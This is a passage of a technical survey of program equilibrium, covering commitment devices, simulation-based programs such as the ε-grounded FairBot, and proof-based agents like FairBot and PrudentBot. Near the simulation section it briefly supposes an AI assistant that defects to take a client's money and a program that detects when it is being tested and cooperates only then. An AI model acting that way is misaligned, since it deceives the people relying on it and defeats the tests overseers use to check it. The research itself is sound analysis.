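In this Prisoner's Dilemma, independent randomisation can produce every average of the four outcomes, because each player's cooperation has the same effect whatever the other does. Many games don't have this property. Take the Battle of the Sexes with these payoffs:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players could see the same fair coin, they could play a on heads and b on tails and average 1.5 each. Programs that toss separate fair coins match only half the time, so each player averages 0.75. To average 1.5 each, the players would have to match every time, and independent programs can do that only by always playing a or always playing b. Tennenholtz acknowledges that his theorem doesn't cover such averages, and leaves mixtures of programs for further study.

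Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, showed that two players can reach any of these averages that gives each player at least their minimax value. Each player submits a commitment device, which determines that player's action from the other player's device. The players choose their devices randomly and independently, but the resulting actions can be correlated.

Suppose each player writes two versions of a program, numbered 0 and 1, and tosses a fair coin to decide which to submit. Both programs play a if the version numbers match and b if they differ. They hold the author of any other text to the minimax value, which is 2/3 in this game. The players always choose the same action and get 1.5 each on average. Neither can gain by always submitting the same version, because the other player's coin still makes a and b equally likely.

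Tennenholtz's language cannot express these programs. Version 0 has to distinguish version 1 from a text that is neither version, but in his language it can detect only that the other text differs from its own. In a richer language, each version can reconstruct the other's text by the method that lets two contracts refer to each other. Peters and Szentes report that the result extends to more than two players, and that in some games such programs give every player more than any of Tennenholtz's programs could.

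### Private information

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. The main theorem of Peters and Szentes concerns games in which each player has private information, such as a firm's own costs. They compare the outcomes that contracts can support with those that a *mechanism designer* can support. The designer is a trusted party that collects confidential reports and then determines what each player does. Contracts can support every outcome the designer can when everyone knows the payoffs, but generally fewer when players have private information.

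The difficulty is that a firm's contract can reveal what the firm knows. Suppose firm 2 knows which of two oil fields is rich, and firm 1 would do firm 2 a favour in return for learning where to drill. A designer could take firm 2's report and pass it on only if firm 1 had accepted the deal. Without a designer, firm 2 has to submit a different contract for each field so that firm 1's contract can depend on which field is rich. But then firm 1 can submit a contract under which it drills in the rich field and does nothing for firm 2. Firm 2's contract can punish firm 1 for this, but can't stop it from using the information.

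Contracts can limit the harm by committing a player to a set of actions and leaving the final choice for later. The player can then keep some information private while the others write their contracts, but those contracts cannot depend on that information.

Peters and Szentes prove that an equilibrium never needs contracts that tailor the punishment to the deviation. Given the others' contracts, there is some fixed set of punishing commitments that a deviator can always trigger by wording their own contract in the right way, whatever they want to commit to.

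Their proof uses self-reference. If there were no such punishment, then for every response r by the others, there would be some commitment f(r) that the deviator could never combine with r. But the deviator can write a contract that computes the response r of the others' contracts to its own text and then commits to f(r). That contract combines f(r) with r, which contradicts the assumption. Peters and Szentes wanted a precisely specified language because proving that contracts cannot support some outcome requires knowing exactly which contracts a deviator could write.

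Other models of commitment give different results. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) finds that conditional commitments can achieve any feasible payoffs if no player gains by imitating a player with different information and each player expects at least an individually rational payoff given what they know. In *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games* (2011), players also send private messages, and equilibria can then support every outcome that a central designer can. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information conditionally, and gives sufficient conditions for an efficient outcome. Firm 2 could use such a device to reveal the rich field only if firm 1's device guaranteed the favour.

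### Recognising similar programs

Because MIRROR compares texts exactly, it defects against a copy of itself that has a redundant instruction, a renamed variable or, as Howard noticed about his own program, an extra space. Players who can talk beforehand can agree to copy a single published text, but players who write their programs separately need a test that allows for such differences.

A program could delete all spaces and rename variables in a standard way before comparing. The comparison would then ignore differences in formatting, but it would still treat two programs as different if one had a harmless extra instruction. No algorithm can determine in general whether two programs always behave alike, so any workable test can only approximate this.

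In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama uses a test based on common descent. He picks a finite set of instructions that have no effect and calls two programs kin if both can be made from the same program by adding such instructions at the end. With two such instructions to choose from, a program has 2^n descendants with n added instructions. The family is infinite, but one can test membership in finite time by stripping the harmless instructions from the end of each program and comparing what is left.

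A *kin-recognising program* cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else. Its kin behave the same way, so all members of the family cooperate with each other. Any two members form an equilibrium, because if one player switched to a text from outside the family, the other player's program would defect.

In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama asks how such families would do in a large population of programs that meet in pairs. His payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Members of the family earn 3 from each other, and an outsider earns at most 1 from any member. He concludes that the family is evolutionarily stable, meaning a few newcomers with a different strategy could not displace it.

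But some programs outside the family behave exactly as its members do. Adding a harmless instruction to the beginning of a member's program, instead of the end, produces one. The new program cooperates with family members, but they do not recognise it and defect, so it gets 0 and they get 4. It even defects against its own copies, because they are outside the family too. Nakayama calls this program altruistic and attributes its existence to the limits of computation. It can also be seen as an example of the original brittleness, since a harmless change to the text can still prevent recognition even though the family includes more programs. Two families with different ancestors also defect against each other, even though both consist of programs that recognise kin.

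### Conditions on what the other program does

A program could avoid these problems by testing what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) bases such a test on *model checking*, a technique for verifying that a system with finitely many states has a specified property.

A strategy in this model is a decision tree. Each branch has a condition, which can refer to any player's past, present or future actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might cooperate if the other player cooperates, and otherwise defect. An outcome is *coherent* if each player's actions in it agree with the conditions in that player's tree. If both players use this strategy, mutual cooperation is coherent, and neither player can end up cooperating with a defector. Both results hold even if one player words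 the condition differently, for example as "the other player does not fail to cooperate".

However, mutual defection is also coherent, just as it was consistent with two promises to match the other's action. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it can't be used to choose between the two outcomes. Other trees have no coherent outcome, such as one that cooperates only if its own player defects. Larger groups can also have more than one coherent outcome. If every voter votes yes only when all the others do, a unanimous yes and a unanimous no are both coherent.

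Van der Hoek and his co-authors prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no chain of conditions leads back to its starting point. The result covers strategies that respond only to past moves, such as Tit for Tat in a repeated game, but not the single-round case, in which each player's cooperation depends on the other's.

Checking whether a proposed outcome is coherent is quick, but deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions one can check quickly. In the proof, each variable in a logical formula becomes a player who may choose true or false. One more player has a coherent action only if these choices make the formula true. A general method for finding coherent outcomes would therefore find choices that make any such formula true, if they exist.

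### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's theorem allows almost every outcome, so it seems unable to predict which one will occur. In the running example, each player can receive any payoff from 1 to 2.5, depending on the agreement. Folk theorems for repeated games have the same weakness. The theorem is more useful to players who can negotiate before they submit their programs, because they can use it to work out which agreements they can enforce. Players who write their programs separately get little guidance from it.

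Such players can do badly even if each submits a sensible program. Suppose that in the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 submits Tennenholtz's program with an agreement to play a, and player 2 submits it with an agreement to play b. Two copies of either program would be an equilibrium, but these texts differ, so each program treats the other player as a deviator and holds them to their minimax value. Player 1's program does this by playing a with probability 2/3, and player 2's program by playing a with probability 1/3. The players match 4/9 of the time and get 2/3 each, whereas either agreement would have given both of them at least 1.

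*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that can renegotiate in such cases. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default and a rule for which improvements on the default outcome it will accept. When two of these programs meet, they work out the outcome their defaults would produce against each other. If both accept some outcome that is at least as good for each player, they play it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

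DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate. They also show that each player should be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the example, the efficient outcomes are both playing a, both playing b, or letting a shared coin decide between these. Neither player gets less than 1 in any of them, so the players can guarantee themselves 1 each instead of 2/3, without first agreeing on which efficient outcome to aim for.

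This partly answers the objection. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee the players more than this, so the players may still fail to reach an efficient outcome.

The result also requires players to expect that others will not treat a program worse for being willing to renegotiate. This expectation is plausible if programs respond to behaviour, but it fails if they compare texts exactly. For example, adding a renegotiation rule to MIRROR changes its text, so an ordinary MIRROR would defect against it. The programs also need a common rule for choosing among several outcomes that both accept. To work out what their defaults would do against each other, they need a language that lets them do more than compare texts.

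## Running the other program before acting

A program that cooperates only when its opponent's text matches its own defects against a reworded copy of itself. If the agreed language includes an interpreter, a program can instead run its opponent and respond to the resulting action. It then treats two programs that behave alike the same way, even if their texts differ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious program of this kind, here called the copier, runs the opponent's program with the copier's own text as input and plays the move it returns. Neither player in a program game moves first. If one player did, and openly submitted the copier, the other would do best to cooperate, because cooperating against the copier earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

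### Why mutual simulation never ends

If both players submit the copier, the programs run each other forever, because no run can return an action until the run it started has returned one. The same happens with any two programs that each begin by running the other on its own text, regardless of what they would do with the result.

A fixed limit on the depth of simulation stops the regress but lets an opponent profit by defecting. Suppose program 0 always cooperates, and each later program, up to program 10, runs the opponent against the program before it and copies the opponent's move. A player who expects program 10 can submit a program that defects against that exact text and cooperates with everything else. Program 10 runs this program against program 9, sees it cooperate, and cooperates too. The submitted program then defects against program 10, and its player earns 3.

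### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the chain at random instead. His program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, uses a small probability ε and has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program's text as its input, and take the same action.

When two copies meet, player 1's program either cooperates unconditionally, with probability ε, or runs player 2's program and copies its action. Player 2's program, when run, does the same with player 1's, and so on. The chain eventually ends with a run that cooperates unconditionally, and each earlier run copies that cooperation, so player 1 cooperates. The same holds for player 2, so both players cooperate with certainty.

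Counting the first run, the chain has 1/ε runs on average, with no upper limit. If ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains exceed 100.

Every run of the opponent receives the same text as input, so the trick that beats program 10 doesn't work here. If the opponent's program cooperates with probability p against the grounded program, it does so in the simulation and in the actual game alike. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Since cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, the opponent earns

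1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with p, so full cooperation is the best response and earns 2. At exactly 1/2, every p earns 2, and above 1/2, defection is better. Two grounded programs therefore form a program equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld's later note on compatibility gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

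A smaller ε deters defection more strongly but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Average runs in the chain | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 2 |

The two players can choose different values of ε. One can even use ε = 0, which is the plain copier, because the other's program will eventually end the chain. The grounded program also cooperates with programs that search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate. It can still run forever against a program that never halts, so the language needs a rule for that case.

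Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat. The run that cooperates without running the other program corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and each run above it corresponds to a later round. The other player can exploit both strategies slightly. Against "always D", the grounded program earns 1 − ε and its opponent earns 1 + 2ε. The same construction turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs if the strategies respond only to the opponent's last move.

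In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objects that it is wasteful for the programs to keep calling each other. Oesterheld largely agrees, but points out that a clever interpreter could recognise two grounded programs and skip most of the computation by drawing the length of the chain at random and working out the result directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would not even need the length, because copying "cooperate" any number of times gives "cooperate".

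### Should it exploit unconditional cooperators?

The grounded program cooperates with "always C" and earns 2, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Filan finds this "pretty sad". Oesterheld answers that an unconditional cooperator may be part of a larger plan. Its author might have chosen at random from the series of programs described above, in which program 0 always cooperates and each later program tests the opponent against the one before. A program that defects only against program 0 gains 1 when it meets program 0 but loses 2 when it meets program 1, which defects in response, so it loses on average if program 1 is more than half as likely as program 0.

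Whether this matters depends on who wrote the opponent. In real tournaments, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit such programs, since he guesses that about 30% of entries don't work. A program could first check for particular kinds of unconditional cooperator, but he considers this a hack. A player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. It is unclear how to simulate that, because a version that defects is a different program, with different text. Testing the opponent against both versions would also take two runs, and programs that each start two runs may never finish.

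### Three players

The same problem arises with three players, since each program has two opponents to simulate. Suppose each program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the tenth level of simulation has about 613 runs on average.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work out how often such a process stops. Let h be the probability that a run halts. A run halts if it cooperates at once or if both runs it starts halt, so

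h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, the second is smaller and is the probability that the program halts. At ε = 0.05 it is about 5%, so the program runs forever about 95% of the time. Raising ε above 1/2 fixes this, but then the program ignores the other players more than half the time.

In some games, simulating one other player is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose three players each choose whether to cooperate, which gives 1 to everybody including themselves, or defect, which lets them keep 2. Each player's program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise picks one of the other players at random, runs that player's program and copies its action. If player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains an average of q by defecting but loses an average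 of 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) because the others defect too, so the switch brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because each defection takes 1 from every other player.

Cooper and colleagues also give a game in which this matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everybody, or defect, which gives 8 to themselves alone, so defecting gains a player 5. Player 1 can do nothing, transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3, or transfer 3 from player 3 to player 2. If player 2 defects, player 3 can defect in response, but that lowers player 2's payoff by only 3, so player 1 must also take 3 from player 2 to deter the defection. If player 1's program runs only player 2's program and the result is a defection, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, and may punish the wrong player.

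### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs use. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and makes no random choices while running. It counts how many numbers, T, come before the first one below ε.

If T = 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, so T = 2. In the simulations with the first number removed, T = 1. In those with the first two removed, T = 0 and the programs act at once. Every simulation has a lower T than the run that started it, so they all stop, however many players there are.

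Each value of T works like a round in an imaginary repeated game that has probability ε of ending after each round. A program can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds, so it can use strategies that Oesterheld's original program cannot, such as defecting forever after a single defection or taking its own last move into account. In the three-player game above, player 1 can check the history and punish whoever defected first.

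Looking at many rounds also lets players enforce a mixed strategy. Suppose an agreement allows a player to take the larger share of some money half the time. Seeing the player take the larger share once doesn't show whether they are keeping to the agreement. But if the players agree on a sequence that alternates between taking the larger share and not taking it, any departure is visible.

The number of runs still grows very fast unless the interpreter stores results. With three such programs and T = 10, a program that repeats every calculation needs 4^10 runs, over a million. Only 31 of these are different, the original run and one for each of the three programs in each of the ten earlier rounds. If the interpreter stores each result when it first computes it, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the programs' rules for responding to the history are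 quick to compute.

### What shared randomness adds

If the players all use one public list of random numbers, their programs simulate the same imaginary game. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a small enough ε, these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimax value, including payoffs that require correlated play. Simulation can then do nearly everything that textual comparison can, without being brittle.

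The players need to agree on a public source of random numbers, and the theorem assumes that they use the same ε. Programs with different values still halt, but they no longer correspond to a single repeated game. To prevent players from gaining by secretly using their own random numbers, the interpreter returns a special symbol instead of a simulated program's action when that program uses private numbers. The other programs can treat this symbol as a deviation.

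Without a public list, each program has to supply its simulations with its own private numbers. This makes joint punishment unreliable, because two players may simulate the same opponent and get different results, and both may differ from what the opponent actually does.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any two pirates can force an equal split by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer has no effect on a defector.

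Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations. Each of the others then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect it, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 14 − 5 × 9/16 ≈ 11.19 when defecting and 10 − 9/16 ≈ 9.44 when cooperating, or 10.75 overall. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. With a public list, the other two would detect the defection together, and pirate 1 would not gain from it.

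This failure depends on the game. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, punishments don't need to coincide. Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are then enough for any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. The Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example has this form.

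Other simulating programs can do better in some games. Suppose player 1 can keep $3, or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 a program that runs player 2's twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return it. If player 2 is instead greedy with probability g, player 2's average payoff is

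(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is never more than 2. A single run would not be enough, because player 2 would then average (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which is 2.25 at g = 1/4. Player 1 can afford two runs because player 2's program doesn't run anything. The programs that count T with private numbers cannot support this outcome.

But without shared randomness, programs that only run other programs cannot deter the pirates from defecting. Cooper and colleagues prove this by considering the depth of simulation that a program's random numbers lead to. A pirate can choose to defect only at or above some depth, and the others can detect this only if their own simulations go deeper. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter pirate 1 from defecting at d, pirate 2 must reach some greater depth e with probability at least 3/4. To deter pirate 2 from defecting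 at e, pirate 1 must go deeper than e with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of d. The proof does not cover programs that run forever as a punishment. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared randomness.

### Paying to simulate

Simulation can also be useful when only one player can do it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), one player can pay a fee to learn the other's action before choosing their own. The other player doesn't know whether this has happened.

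In their main example, Alice has $100,000, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the entire $150,000. In every equilibrium of this game, Bobble is likely to defect and Alice walks out. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a test environment. She trusts the AI if it cooperates in the test and walks out if it defects. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

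| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Bobble can't always cooperate in equilibrium, because Alice would then save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble would do better to defect. Both sides therefore have to randomise. If Bobble defects, Alice does $100,000 worse by trusting blindly than by walking out, so she is indifferent between trusting blindly and paying $7,000 to simulate Bobble when it defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent when Alice trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates otherwise. Alice then averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both get nothing when Alice can't simulate.

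If simulation became cheaper, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that figure depends only on Bobble's payoffs, but Bobble would defect less often. At a fee of $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time and Alice would average $23,750. However, the old equilibrium still exists. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating it isn't worth $7,000, and she walks out.

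Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. More precisely, both must do better when the simulated player publicly commits to an action first than in any equilibrium of the original game. (The theorem also sets aside certain ties between payoffs.)

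In other games simulation can hurt one player or both. If one player wins by guessing the other's number, simulation helps the guesser at the other's expense. It can even hurt the player who uses it. Consider this game, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the players can settle on Down and Left, which gives the row player 2. If the row player always simulates, the column player in effect moves first and can choose Right, knowing that the row player will respond with Up. The row player then gets only 1.

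Cheap simulation hurts both players when cooperation requires a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business together that earns each of them 100. One partner protects the profits with a four-letter password, which the other could try to guess. A wrong guess leads to prison, so without simulation the other doesn't guess and the business goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the other can use it to learn the password and take the money. The first partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

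The trust result also depends on simulation revealing the exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, find that simulation that reveals only the probabilities may fail to help both players, even in games where trust is the only obstacle. Alice's case suggests why, because she gains from trusting an AI as long as it defects less than 20% of the time. Bobble could set the probability just below that and leave her almost nothing to cover the fee. This weaker kind of simulation can still help, for example if the simulating player can choose how much to trust, or if cooperation depends on some privacy.

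Simulation also fails if a program can tell that it is in a test, because it could then cooperate in the test and defect in the actual game. A program game can prevent this by giving every run the same kind of input. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this may be harder with AI agents outside such a game, as situations become more complicated and agents more capable.

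## Proving what the other program will do

Two programs that run each other may never stop. A programmer can often work out what a program will return by reading its text instead of running it. For example, reading "always C" is enough to see that it cooperates with everyone. If the agreed language includes a way to search for mathematical proofs, a program can reason about its opponent in the same way.

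The simplest program of this kind cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Like the grounded program in the previous section, FairBot responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

### Formal proofs and soundness

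A *formal system* has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A program can check a proof line by line without interpreting the sentences. It can also search for a proof by checking every possible text, shortest first.

FairBot uses *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Every program can be coded as a number, called its Gödel code, so PA can express statements about what a program does as statements about numbers. Proofs can be coded in the same way, so PA can also express "the sentence X has a proof in PA", which logicians write as □X.

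A formal system is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*. In the running example, an opponent gets 2 if both programs cooperate and at most 1 if FairBot defects, so no program can earn more than 2 against FairBot.

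FairBot is not strictly a program, because it searches for a proof without limit and never stops if there is none. Barasz and colleagues instead treat it as a formula of arithmetic that is true of exactly those opponents with which it cooperates. Limiting the length of the proofs turns it into a program that always halts, but the argument for cooperation is easier to follow without the limit.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

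Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes P true. If P has no proof, both copies defect, which makes P false. Both cases seem consistent. One might even expect the search to fail, because proving that one copy cooperates would apparently require showing that the other copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on.

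*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. The theorem is that if PA proves □P → P (if P has a proof, then P), then PA proves P.

If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □P → P is true. PA can prove this implication from FairBot's text, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves P. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

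The formula □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts PA will accept this for every sentence P, so it is surprising that PA can prove it only when PA can also prove P. Suppose P is the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this claim only if it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

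The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about PA:

- If PA proves X, it also proves □X, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can carry out.
- PA proves that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then Y has one.
- PA proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

It also needs a sentence S that refers to itself, built by the same method as the reciprocal contract. S is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P", or □S → P. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. The rest takes five steps.

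1. If S has a proof, then □S has one too, by the third fact. Since S is equivalent to □S → P, the proofs of S and □S combine into a proof of P. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves □S → □P.
2. PA proves □P → P by assumption. Together with step 1, this gives □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S.
4. Since PA proves S, it proves □S, by the first fact.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give P.

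The self-referring sentence S replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs, so the derivation fits in a few lines and never has to follow one FairBot's proof search into the other's.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot responds only to proofs of cooperation. A proof that FairBot defects would not make it defect, so only predictions of cooperation can be self-fulfilling.

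Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. A proof of "A and B" yields proofs of both, so it would make "A and B" true, and Löb's theorem again shows that such a proof exists. The argument works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and often for FairBots that use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose axioms include the false claim that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one whose axioms include the claim that PA is consistent.

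### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with "always C" and earns 2, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Oesterheld defended the grounded program against the same complaint by arguing that an unconditional cooperator might be part of a larger plan. Barasz and colleagues take the complaint more seriously. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate and make this person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the person does. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays "always C", and nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

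Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against "always D".

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. "Always C" fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests.

The second test needs the extra axiom because it requires proving that a search for a proof fails. FairBot defects against "always D" only because PA has no proof that "always D" cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the sentence that "always D" cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. Showing that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

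PrudentBot and FairBot are what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler modal agents. "Always C" and "always D" are also modal agents. MIRROR is not, because a modal agent acts the same way against any two programs that provably behave alike.

When two modal agents play each other, their definitions always determine exactly one outcome, whereas two promises to match the other player's action do not. The reason is that a modal agent's choice depends only on whether statements about the opponent's action are provable, not directly on the action.

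One can work out the result by hand, using a method named after the logician Saul Kripke. It assigns each program an action at each level, starting from level 0. At level 0, every sentence counts as provable, as if PA were inconsistent. At a higher level, a sentence counts as provable in PA if it was true at all lower levels, and as provable in PA+1 if it was true at all lower levels, ignoring level 0. Each program's action eventually stops changing, and that final action is the one the program really takes.

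| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against "always D" | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against "always D" | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against "always C" | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with PA for both tests, against its copy | C | D | D | D |

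The last two rows show the effect of the extra axiom. Both versions of PrudentBot cooperate with "always D" at level 0, where everything is provable. Because of this, the version that uses PA for both tests cannot prove at level 1 that its copy defects against "always D", so it defects against the copy. The original version's second test excludes level 0, so it keeps cooperating with its copy.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against "always C" if its move depends only on how the opponent treats it. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return. "Always C" provably cooperates too, so the agent must treat the two the same way.

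No modal agent, including PrudentBot, is the best one against every opponent. A program that Barasz and colleagues call TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with "always D", so it defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they have no formal argument for ignoring such programs.

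### Limiting the length of the proof

A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look only at proofs of at most k characters. Their version of FairBot is DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it.

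The limit on proof length can change the outcome. CUPOD(10) cooperates with "always D" because even the obvious proof that "always D" defects is longer than ten characters. CUPOD with a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, finds the proof and defects.

Löb's original theorem is not enough here, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k characters. Critch proved a bounded version in 2019. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the formal system proves that, for every large enough k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then, by Critch's theorem, the system proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

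This general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as k has digits, and the number of digits grows much more slowly than k (a billion has only ten). So for large k, the proof of p(k) fits within k characters, and the programs find it.

For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". A short enough proof of p(k) would make it true, so two copies of DUPOC cooperate when k is large, and they get 2 each. For CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". A short enough proof of p(k) would again make it true, so two copies of CUPOD defect and get 1 each. CUPOD does worse against its copy even though it cooperates by default, while DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

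Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the DUPOC question at several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that both programs would defect, usually because they expected the search to reach its limit without finding a proof.

CUPOD defects only against programs that defect against it, so it never exploits an opponent, but opponents can exploit it. DUPOC can exploit others but is never exploited. It also rewards players for writing programs that are easy to analyse. If an opponent's code is too complicated for a proof of its cooperation to fit within k characters, DUPOC defects even if the opponent would have cooperated.

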